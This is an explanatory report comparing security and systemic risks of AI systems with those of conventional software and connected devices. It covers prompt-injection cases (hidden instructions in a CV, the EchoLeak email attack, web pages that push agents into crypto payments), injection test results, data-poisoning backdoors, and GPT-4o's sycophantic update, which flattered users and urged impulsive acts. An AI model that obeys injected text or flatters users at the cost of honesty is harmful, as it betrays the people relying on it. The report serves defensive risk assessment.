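# How the security and systemic risks of AI systems differ from those of earlier software and connected devices

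## Earlier software, connected devices and AI systems: what is compared

In a security risk assessment, assessors try to work out how a computer system could fail or be attacked, how much damage would follow, and what its owner should do about it. Most of the methods were developed for software that programmers write by hand. Assessors later extended them to physical products that connect to a network, and are now extending them to artificial intelligence.

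### The three kinds of system

Earlier software means programs whose rules a person wrote. A spreadsheet, for example, adds up a column by following a programmer's instructions. A connected device, also called an Internet-of-Things (IoT) device, is a physical product with a computer and a network link, such as a home camera that sends video to its owner's phone. An AI system has a learned model at its core, which is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A chatbot that drafts emails, for example, uses a language model, which reads and produces text. If the chatbot can also choose and carry out a series of actions with tools such as a browser, a database or a command line, it is an agent.

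The categories overlap a lot. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, use "AI model" for the learned parameters alone (the numbers that training produces) and "AI system" for the model plus everything around it, including sensors, hardware and hand-written rules. A video doorbell that recognises faces, for example, is a connected device that runs an operating system written by programmers and contains a learned model. A burglar might get past it with the factory password, through a bug in the video software, or by wearing something that confuses the face matching. Only the last of these attacks exploits the learned model. *Summary of Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that AI systems remain open to traditional attacks and that their developers often neglect security.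 In *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, the law lecturer Jim Dempsey (2021) argues that "AI models are software programs" and that existing policies for handling software flaws should therefore cover AI by default.

In this report, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to make a system do what its owner does not want. A failure is harmful or wrong behaviour, whether or not anyone attacked the system. For example, a doorbell that unlocks the door for a stranger because the light was poor has failed, even though no one attacked it.

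Learned models are also vulnerable to some attacks that are specific to them. In prompt injection, an attacker places text where a language model will read it, and the model follows the text as an instruction. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model misbehaves. This can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

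### How an assessor checks ordinary software

Programs consist largely of parts that other people wrote, so a security assessment starts with a list of components. The formal version of this list is called a software bill of materials. The assessor then checks each component against Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Each entry has a number, such as CVE-2026-1731 for a flaw in software from BeyondTrust, a company that sells remote-access tools.

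The catalogue is a voluntary international effort, and the organisations that assign CVE numbers are often the suppliers of the faulty products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, by leaking secrets, altering data or stopping the system. An insecure factory setting normally counts, but behaviour with no security impact does not, so the catalogue leaves out most failures. A spreadsheet that rounds badly or a chatbot that gives poor advice, for example, will usually get no CVE number.

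The flaw is then scored for severity from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), based on factors such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attacker needs an account first, and how much damage a successful attack would do. The US National Vulnerability Database labels current scores of 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and those of 9.0 or above "critical". This base score measures severity, not risk, though people often confuse the two. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), from the association of incident-response teams that maintains the system, has a section on this mistake. Additional "threat" and "environmental" metrics let the assessor adjust the score for what attackers are doing and where the software runs. For example, a critical flaw on a machine with no network connection may be less urgent than a medium one on a public web server.

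Then the supplier issues a patch, a change to the program that removes the vulnerability, and the owner installs it. If no patch exists, the owner may switch off the affected feature or block access to it. Finally, someone repeats the attack to confirm that it no longer works, and reruns the ordinary tests to confirm that the patch broke nothing else.

This routine is under heavy strain in 2026, and little of that strain comes from flaws in AI systems. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 new CVE entries for the year by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tally was 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, so an owner who patches strictly by score spends most of the effort on the rest.

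NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, has also fallen behind in annotating entries. It used to aim to add severity scores and product lists to every entry. Its staff annotated nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but could not clear the backlog. Since 15 April 2026, they have given priority to entries that meet certain criteria (NIST, 2026). An assessor who looks up a lesser-known component may now find an entry to which NIST has added nothing.

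Attackers can exploit a newly published flaw within days. An autonomous AI research agent discovered the BeyondTrust flaw. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, reports that Google's researchers saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its publication, and five more groups within seven.

### What the routine takes for granted

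The buffer overflow is a classic bug. For example, a program sets aside room for a 64-character name but never checks the length of the input. If an attacker sends 500 characters, the surplus spills into neighbouring memory, and with some skill the attacker can make the program run instructions hidden in it.

This bug is easy to deal with. A programmer can point to the line where the length check is missing. The same input gives the same output, so anyone who sends the 500 characters to the same version under the same conditions can reproduce the fault. A programmer can then test the fix by adding the check, sending the long name again and confirming that the program rejects it.

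How vulnerabilities are counted also depends on these properties. To decide whether a report describes one vulnerability or two, a CVE numbering authority considers whether a programmer could fix each independently. If a buffer overflow happens only after an integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space allotted to it, the CVE Program counts the two as one vulnerability. Musser and colleagues call the whole category of such vulnerabilities "patch-to-fix".

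Some bugs in ordinary software depend on timing and show up once in ten thousand runs. Others arise when two programs that are each correct interact in a way neither programmer foresaw. Still, engineers can usually narrow such a fault down, reproduce it in a laboratory and test a correction. These steps are harder with a learned model. The fault arises from the data and the training together and usually has no single line of code to correct, and many chatbots choose their words partly at random, which makes a fault harder to reproduce. Severity scores also fit such faults poorly. Musser and colleagues nonetheless hold that assessors can analyse AI risks under the standard frameworks, extending or adjusting them where they fall short.

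### What connected devices changed

Connected devices were the first serious challenge to the routine. An attacker who takes over a word processor can steal or destroy documents, but one who takes over a car might gain control of the brakes. Many devices also have small, cheap computers that cannot run the usual security software, and their makers often provide only a weak way of delivering updates, or none. A device that cannot verify who sent an update may install an attacker's code as it would any other update.

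Cars and appliances also stay in use for many years. In *Managing Risk for the Internet of Things*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, Lewis (2016) gave the average age of an American car as 12 years and noted that people replace a refrigerator about every 15. Lewis found this reassuring because connected models would spread slowly and later buyers would get safer ones. The same figures also mean that a connected car with a poor update channel can keep its original flaws for well over a decade. The US Department of Homeland Security was more concerned, warning in *Strategic Principles for Securing the Internet of Things* (2016) that security had not kept up with deployment and that the gap was creating substantial safety and economic risks.

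Much of the framework in Lewis's report carries over to AI. Its central claim is that vulnerability is a bad predictor of risk, because risk also depends on whether an attacker has a reason to attack and whether the attack would have consequences that matter. Hacking a refrigerator spoils some milk, for example, and someone who hacks a lift must still defeat three or four mechanical safety systems. Billions of connected devices were in use when Lewis wrote, and he knew of no death attributed to one.

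Lewis proposed sorting devices by three measures. The first is the value of their data, since health records are worth much more to a thief than tyre pressure readings. The second is how critical their function is, which is far higher for a jet engine in flight than for a refrigerator. The third is the scalability of failure. An attacker can achieve what Lewis called "mass effect" by seizing one device that controls many others or by hitting many devices at once. He gave the example of British smart meters. Some could cut a household off from the grid, and all used the same software, so one piece of malicious code might disconnect thousands of homes.

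He added autonomy to these, calling it a "key determinant" of the risk. A device is safer when a person can override it. He objected to a Californian requirement for thermostats that a utility could adjust remotely without the householder being able to change the setting back.

The measures have held up better than some of the estimates Lewis made with them. He thought it very improbable that anyone would hack consumer devices on a scale that mattered, and wrote that "Botnets are not that frightening anymore". A botnet is a group of hijacked machines that an attacker directs at a target. In October of the same year, a botnet called Mirai, made up largely of cameras and video recorders, overwhelmed the internet company Dyn and left many Americans unable to reach Twitter or Netflix for hours. The sites came back the same day, which is consistent with Lewis's argument that societies absorb more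 disruption than forecasters expect.

### Four questions for any system

The value of the data and the criticality of the function apply to AI unchanged. A model that suggests recipes and one that suggests insulin doses differ in what they can damage, as they would if a programmer had written every line. Scalability and autonomy need restating, and the comparison also needs to cover whether a person has time to intervene and how anyone would notice that something had gone wrong. Lewis came close to the first of these additions with his example of a driver who is busy texting when the car suddenly hands back control, since a human override is of little use if the human has no time to use it. He offered no measure for the second, which was reasonable because the blackouts and crashes he considered are hard to miss.

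An assessor can put the resulting questions to a spreadsheet, a camera or a chatbot:

- Reach: how many people or organisations would the same failure hit at the same time? Separate products can share a failure if they make correlated errors, that is, if they go wrong on the same cases more often than chance would explain.
- Autonomy: what can the system do without a person approving each action?
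- Speed relative to oversight: how does the time to harm, which runs from the start of a failure to damage that nobody can undo, compare with the time a person needs to notice and step in?
- Difficulty of detection: would anyone know? The worst case is a silent failure, in which the output looks plausible and no alarm goes off.

None of these problems is unique to AI, and AI systems are not always worse than older technology. A wrong formula in a spreadsheet can go unnoticed for years. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it for every user at once, while an old connected camera may never receive an update.

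### Two meanings of systemic risk

People in different fields use the term "systemic risk" differently. In finance, it is the danger that trouble at one institution spreads to others until the whole system stops working. A bank that fails cannot repay the banks that lent to it, and a fund that sells in a panic pushes down the price of assets that other funds hold. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, a money-market fund that held its debt could no longer repay investors in full, and investors then pulled cash out of similar funds, many of which held none of that debt. Because the danger comes from the connections between firms, a regulator who inspects each firm separately can miss it.

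The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the term "systemic risk" differently. It applies the term to risks from the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. These risks include large effects on the EU market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale through the products and services built on such a model. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Developers of models in this class must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

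A risk can be systemic in one of these senses but not the other. Suppose every bank in a country bought the same small credit-scoring model, and the model misjudged the same borrowers everywhere. A financial regulator would have good reason to call that a systemic risk, but it would not be one under the AI Act, because the model does a single job and took little computing power to train. The Act does have separate rules for credit scoring.

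A comparison that includes both meters and spreadsheets needs a broad definition of systemic risk. Here it means the risk that one failure damages a whole sector or population, through shared exposure or by spreading between dependent systems. Lewis similarly described systemic risk as major disruption from an attack on one critical node, such as the power grid, or on a great many targets at once. He was describing attacks, but a faulty update that reaches every customer at once can do similar damage.

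## Finding the weakness: written code or learned behaviour

After listing a system's parts, an assessor looks for weaknesses in them. It helps to sort these by what a repair would have to change. Some are in the code, which a programmer would edit, and some are in the configuration, which an administrator would adjust. In AI systems, a weakness can also lie in what the model learned in training. The model then does the wrong thing even though every line of code works as its author intended and every setting is sensible.

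The video doorbell described earlier has all three kinds of weakness. A spreadsheet or a camera with no learned model has weaknesses only in its code and configuration.

### Code and configuration

Simple configuration weaknesses do a great deal of damage. Mirai, the botnet that overwhelmed Dyn in 2016, spread by trying about 60 common factory user names and passwords on every device it could reach. This got it into hundreds of thousands of cameras and recorders without a sophisticated exploit. Since April 2024, British law has banned makers of consumer devices from shipping them all with the same password.

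AI companies make the same kind of mistake. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log lines, some containing users' chats, which could be read without tricking the model. AI systems can also have the code weaknesses found in earlier software. Developers often share trained models in a file format called pickle, which can hold program instructions as well as numbers, and a computer that loads a malicious file will run those instructions. A scanner can check for them much as it would check an email attachment.

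Public catalogues list far fewer weaknesses in learned behaviour than in written code. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public sources and found 40 vulnerability entries in the AI Vulnerability Database, an open catalogue of weaknesses in learned models, all of them from 2022 and 2023. By comparison, the CVE catalogue gains tens of thousands of entries a year. An assessor who finds no entry for a model has therefore learned almost nothing about its weaknesses and will have to test it.

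Krawczyk and colleagues also cite an analysis of 500 recorded attacks on AI systems, in which 53.6% targeted the model, 35.2% the data and 11.2% the deployment. The records came from a collection devoted to AI-specific techniques, which would probably not include data theft from an unsecured database. The low share for deployment is therefore not a good reason to spend little time on passwords.

### SQL injection and its repair

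Programs send commands to most databases in a language called SQL. Suppose an online shop lets customers look up their orders by surname. The shop's program starts with an unfinished command, roughly "find the orders of the customer named", followed by an opening quotation mark. It adds whatever the customer typed and a closing quotation mark, then sends the command to the database.

This works for Smith but fails for O'Brien, because the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and cannot parse the letters that follow. An attacker can exploit this deliberately by typing a quotation mark and then a command, perhaps one that lists every customer's address. The database receives a single line of text, and because the attacker's part is valid SQL, the database runs the command.

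The repair is a parameterised query. The program first sends the command with a blank for the surname, and the database works out what the command does. The program then sends the surname separately, and the database only compares it with the surnames on file. The attacker's text now matches no customer, and O'Brien can see the orders. An assessor can check this by reading the code. If the program passes every typed value as a parameter, no surname can run as a command, including ones no tester thought of.

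Programmers took a long time to adopt the fix. The security company Malwarebytes dates the first documented exploit to 1998, and such attacks peaked only around 2010. They are now rare on websites but still happen because people still write and run programs that build commands the old way.

### Prompt injection: one stream of tokens

A recruiter's AI system might tell a language model to assess whether a CV meets the requirements, and then give it the CV. A candidate could hide a line in the CV, perhaps in white text on a white background, telling the model to approve the application. If the model follows the hidden instruction, it has treated the candidate's data as a command, as in the shop example. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker doesn't interact with the AI system directly, but writes something that it will later read.

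The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. Its author, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, thinks prompt injection's resemblance to SQL injection misleads experienced security staff, because they expect an equivalent of the parameterised query and there isn't one.

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV arrive in the same sequence and go through the same calculation, so an engineer can't keep them apart as in a database, which has one procedure for carrying out commands and another for comparing values. To limit buffer overflow attacks, newer processors can similarly mark an area of memory as data and refuse to run anything stored in it.

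Developers try to mark the boundary by putting labels around outside text and training models to rank a developer's instructions above anything in a document. These measures help, and David C cites Microsoft's finding that marking the data makes injection harder. But models follow the labels through learned behaviour, which can fail. Willison (2025) quotes the security writers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, who hold that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges" and that attackers can imitate each proposed marker or claim priority over it.

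David C suggests borrowing a different idea from older software, the confused deputy. This is a program that a user with less authority tricks into misusing its own. In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described the case that gave the problem its name. Users of a shared computer could tell a compiler where to save its output, and one user gave the name of the file that held the billing records. The user had no permission to alter that file, but the compiler did, and overwrote it.

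Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program use the requester's permissions for the requester's files. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and says no such fix exists for it. He concludes that owners should try to make prompt injection rarer and less damaging, and should consider not using a language model where they cannot accept the remaining risk. He also warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and against filters that look for known attack phrases, which attackers can reword endlessly.

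This argument is about how present models work, so David C says only that injection "may never" be fully preventable. It doesn't rule out a model with two separate channels. Developers can also rebuild some of the separation outside the model. David C points to a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, in which one model plans the whole task from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns only the values the plan needs. Much as in a parameterised query, the plan exists before the outside text arrives, so an attacker can still put a false fact in an email but cannot add a step to the plan.

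But people often want an agent because it can read something and change its plan. A simpler rule, which David C calls attractive, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The Record, a security news site, reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The damage an injection can do depends on the permissions the owner has granted.

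Attackers are already using the technique. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get visiting agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

A real incident often involves more than one kind of weakness. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let an attacker extract private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, without the victim clicking on anything. The attacker sent an email containing instructions. When the victim later asked Copilot about something related, the model followed those instructions and wrote private data into a web address, which the surrounding program then fetched. A filter should have removed the address but missed one way of writing it. The flaw has a CVE number,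 and Microsoft could correct the filter like any other code, but that correction does not make the model less likely to follow instructions in an email.

### How often prompt injection works in late 2026

If owners can only reduce the risk, they will want to know how much developers have reduced it. Published attack success rates for recent models range from zero to above 90%, mostly because the tests differ.

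In a public contest in November 2026, people tried to break 24 models. They succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against the hardest to break, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and on 11.4% against the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the public results of Gray Swan, a company that tests models independently. Its contests collect jailbreaks, in which a user talks a model out of its rules, as well as injections, so the rates may mix the two.

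OpenAI classifies prompt-injection attacks by how they reach the model. According to its October figures, reported by Cross, GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection. The failure rate for indirect attacks, 2.87%, was nearly 300 times the 0.01% rate for direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads email or web pages.

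Anthropic published the most detailed results in September, in the system card (a report on a new model's tests) for Claude Fable 5.1. One test used 1,804 fixed attacks that the testers had picked from earlier contests because they worked on many models. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts against other developers' models, an attacker succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model and between 24% and 53% of the time against most.

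Anthropic points out that a fixed set of attacks makes a model look more secure than it is, because real attackers adapt. Most of its other tests therefore used an automated attacker that had practised on the test scenarios. The browser test used attacks that testers had developed against an older Claude model. The safeguards in the last column include a detector that inspects incoming text for injected instructions and, in the browser test, a second filter that blocks dangerous actions.

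| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no injection safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once | Successful attempts, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% |
| Controlling a computer screen | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |

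The two coding rows use the same 40 scenarios and differ only in that the stronger attacker had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. This change affected another model, Claude Opus 5, even more, raising its rate from 2.68% to 90.93%. Judged by the first figure alone, it would have seemed fairly safe. However, Anthropic calls the set-up highly permissive, which seems fair because a real attacker rarely gets to practise on the exact system and then try 200 times unnoticed.

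When a filter classifies a request as hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1. In the coding tests, all of the stronger attacker's successes came from requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and none came from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 can resist the attacks, because the filter determined which requests reached it, and those may have carried weaker attacks. An assessor should therefore test the product customers will use, since a model other than the one named may answer some of their requests.

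Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed, though less so than the single-attempt success rate would suggest. VentureBeat reported that in a screen-control test without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gave way to a single attempt 17.8% of the time and to at least one of 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would already be about 95% after 15 attempts (1 − 0.822^15). The measured rate is lower even after 200, so some scenarios must be much harder to break than others, and the average rate is a poor guide to any particular scenario.

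The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, while Fable 5.1 does well at screen control but worse at coding. These results are not good evidence of a trend, because the attackers changed as well. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) described the commonly used robustness tests as saturated, meaning that OpenAI's latest models scored too well for the tests to be informative, and the company trained its own automated attacker to find new weaknesses. PromptArmor, a security vendor, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one with any successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is true that a score of zero shows only that one collection of attacks failed. A parameterised query doesn't need such a score, because it works for every input.

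### Altered inputs

Image classifiers have an older weakness of this kind. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to a photograph too slight for people to notice could make a classifier put it in the wrong category. A year later, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy produced the best-known example. A classifier labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after they added a faint pattern.

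Their explanation relies mostly on addition. A computer stores a colour picture 224 pixels square as a list of 150,528 brightness values. A simple classifier could multiply each value by a weight, add up the results and label the picture "panda" if the total is above zero. In this example, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, and the panda picture scores 3.

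An attacker who knows the weights darkens each value by one step where the weight is positive and brightens it by one step where the weight is negative. Each change moves the total by only about 0.00004, but all 150,528 changes move it in the same direction. The total falls by about 5.9, to −2.9, and the answer is no longer "panda". Random speckle of the same strength would typically move the total by about 0.015, because most of the changes would cancel out. A classifier can therefore cope well with a grainy photograph and still fail on an altered one that looks perfect.

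Real classifiers are much more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave enough like one when the changes are small. An attacker can also easily adapt the calculation used in training. Training software works out how to adjust the weights to improve the answer, and an attacker can use nearly the same calculation to adjust the picture and make the answer worse. Someone with no access to the model can often train a similar one and use it to work out how to alter the pictures.

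The alteration can also be a physical object. In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames that could make a face-recognition system identify the wearer as someone else. Lewis's question about motive still applies, since a burglar who can get in through a window has little reason to print special spectacles to fool a doorbell.

Training a classifier on altered pictures makes it more resistant to alterations of that type, but often less accurate on ordinary pictures. Many other defences were later defeated. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference and got past six completely and one partly. The developers of those defences had mostly tested them against attacks that were not designed to get around them. Testing against a fixed list of prompt injections has the same weakness.

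### Poisoned training data

Prompt injection and altered inputs affect a model that is already in use. Data poisoning happens earlier, while the developer is still gathering training data. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of a model's training text, such as 0.1%. This made large models look safer, because they train on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the study described next.

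Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

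The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score of how improbable a text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger means the output is noticeably garbled, and the perplexity of the poisoned models' output rose by more than 200.

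Souly and colleagues then taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. In another test, they planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, a later and shorter round of training, so that the model would answer harmful requests it normally refuses. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. In the fine-tuning test, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

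The 250-document result has limits. The behaviours were simple, and one of them, producing gibberish, is more an annoyance than a danger. Nobody knows yet whether a complicated backdoor, such as one that makes an agent leak files in certain situations, would need many more documents. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers carry out before release, and the German-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training the model on clean text. The models were also small by 2026 standards. The researchers put the documents into the training set themselves, whereas an attacker would have to get them past a developer's filters.

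The study does undermine the idea that enough good data will cancel out the bad. Backdoors are also hard to find by testing. So assessors have to do much of their work on poisoning before training, and this work is more like checking a supplier than reading code. They need to find out where the data came from, who could have changed it, and whether anyone kept a copy to compare against. If a company fine-tunes a bought model on its own customer emails, anyone with an email account may be able to change the training data.

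## Counting who is exposed to the same failure at once

After finding a weakness, an assessor needs to know how many others are exposed to it. A poisoned model that only one laboratory uses is a nuisance, but thousands of companies may build products on a popular one. For conventional software, the assessor can count fairly mechanically by identifying the faulty component and finding every product that contains it. For learned models, this method can undercount, because two models that share no component may still fail on the same cases.

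### Shared passwords and shared updates

Failures affected huge numbers of people at once long before chatbots existed. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked the 2016 botnet by watching for its probes across 4.7 million internet addresses. Mirai took over devices by trying factory passwords. It infected nearly 65,000 in its first 20 hours, grew to a steady 200,000 to 300,000, and peaked at about 600,000.

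The victims had little in common except their suppliers. The market shares and design decisions of a few electronics makers largely determined which devices ended up in the botnet, and 41.5% of the infections were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam. Owners in different countries would not have thought they shared a risk. An assessor could see it only by counting devices by manufacturer and factory login.

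Device botnets have since grown. The web security company Cloudflare (2025) estimated that one, Aisuru, had infected one to four million machines. Its largest attack reached 29.7 terabits per second, about 50 times the traffic of Mirai's attack on the security journalist Brian Krebs. In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted Aisuru and three other botnets, which together had hijacked more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026).

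It's hard to tell how much this helped. Cloudflare (2026) counted 251 attacks above one terabit per second in the third quarter of 2026, down from 805 in the second, and linked the fall to the police action. But the company's report on the first half of the year lists 935 such attacks, which leaves only about 130 for the first quarter, so the number rose about sixfold in the quarter right after the takedown. Mirai-type traffic still made up 46.5% of the network-layer attack traffic that Cloudflare blocked in the third quarter, ten years after Mirai's source code became public.

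An ordinary mistake can have even greater reach. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The file made Falcon look for a twenty-first value where there were only twenty, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. They included machines at airlines, hospitals and broadcasters, because organisations that cannot tolerate an outage are the ones that buy this kind of protection. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not start up properly to receive a correction, so someone had to go to each one and delete the file by hand.

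### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). This tendency to please users at the expense of honesty is usually called sycophancy.

The trouble came from the last stage of training, when a developer scores the model's answers and adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to reward answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement when the company tested it separately.

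The combined update also generally did well in automated tests before release, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, perhaps because it told them what they wanted to hear. Some of the company's expert testers, however, reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the good results, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

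The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A centrally run model has a real advantage here, because no one had to visit 8.5 million computers to fix it.

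OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives 500 million weekly users for ChatGPT. The number exposed was lower, because some of them will have used a different model or stayed away that weekend, but OpenAI did not publish it. The number harmed is even harder to estimate. A computer running CrowdStrike's software either crashed or didn't, whereas the effect of a flattering chatbot depends on what the user asks. Someone who wanted a pasta recipe was not harmed, but someone who wanted encouragement to stop taking a prescribed medicine may have been seriously harmed.

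An assessor whose company builds on another firm's model starts the count by asking the same questions as for a software component: which model it is, which version, who else uses it, and whether the supplier can change it without telling anyone. Those questions would be enough if everyone involved used unrelated models.

### Separately built models that make the same mistakes

The usual protection against a shared fault is to buy from more than one supplier. A hospital with half its computers on a rival's security software would have kept that half running in July 2024. This protection depends on the suppliers making different mistakes, but even programmers working separately sometimes make the same ones. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of the same program, written separately by students at two universities, and found that they failed on the same inputs much more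 often than they would have by chance.

Language models have more reasons to fail together, because their developers train them on much of the same public text, use similar designs, and often learn from one another's published methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap in errors among more than 350 models by taking the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counting how often they gave the same wrong answer. Counting all agreement would not have isolated this overlap, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 80% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated.

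One dataset came from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard on which 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose at random. On average, they did so 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 349 models agreed on the wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

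Some pairs of models were almost identical in the wrong answers they chose. A Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, and the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. An assessor working from a list of suppliers would have counted them as separate.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design tended to agree more often, and so did more accurate models. On HELM, coming from the same company added about two percentage points to a pair's rate of agreement, while raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between the models) added more than five. This is a problem for a company that wants a backup for its best model, because it will usually pick another of the best models, and those have the most similar errors.

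It also weakens the common practice of having one model mark another's work. If both make the same mistake, the marker scores the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that the markers overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same developer. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and multiple-choice questions differ greatly from the work agents do now, so the exact percentages may not apply to current systems.

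### How many independent opinions there are

Statisticians have a formula for how much a group of judges with overlapping errors is worth. Suppose N judges each estimate something, such as the chance that a loan will go bad, and their errors all have the same variance, a measure of how widely they scatter. If the errors are unrelated, averaging the estimates divides the variance by N. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the average has a variance of (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N times the original. Asking how many unrelated judges would do equally well gives

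effective number of judges = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to language models that answered true-or-false style questions. Each of four small models was run several times, and errors in separate runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. Ten copies of a model are then equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent judges. Adding more copies barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, about 1.5 here. Errors in different models had a correlation of 0.40, at which ten judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

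The researchers also let copies of one model trade against each other in a simulated prediction market, where the price should combine what all the traders know. Ten copies got 67.6% of questions right. One copy alone got 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Markets with 40 copies did no better.
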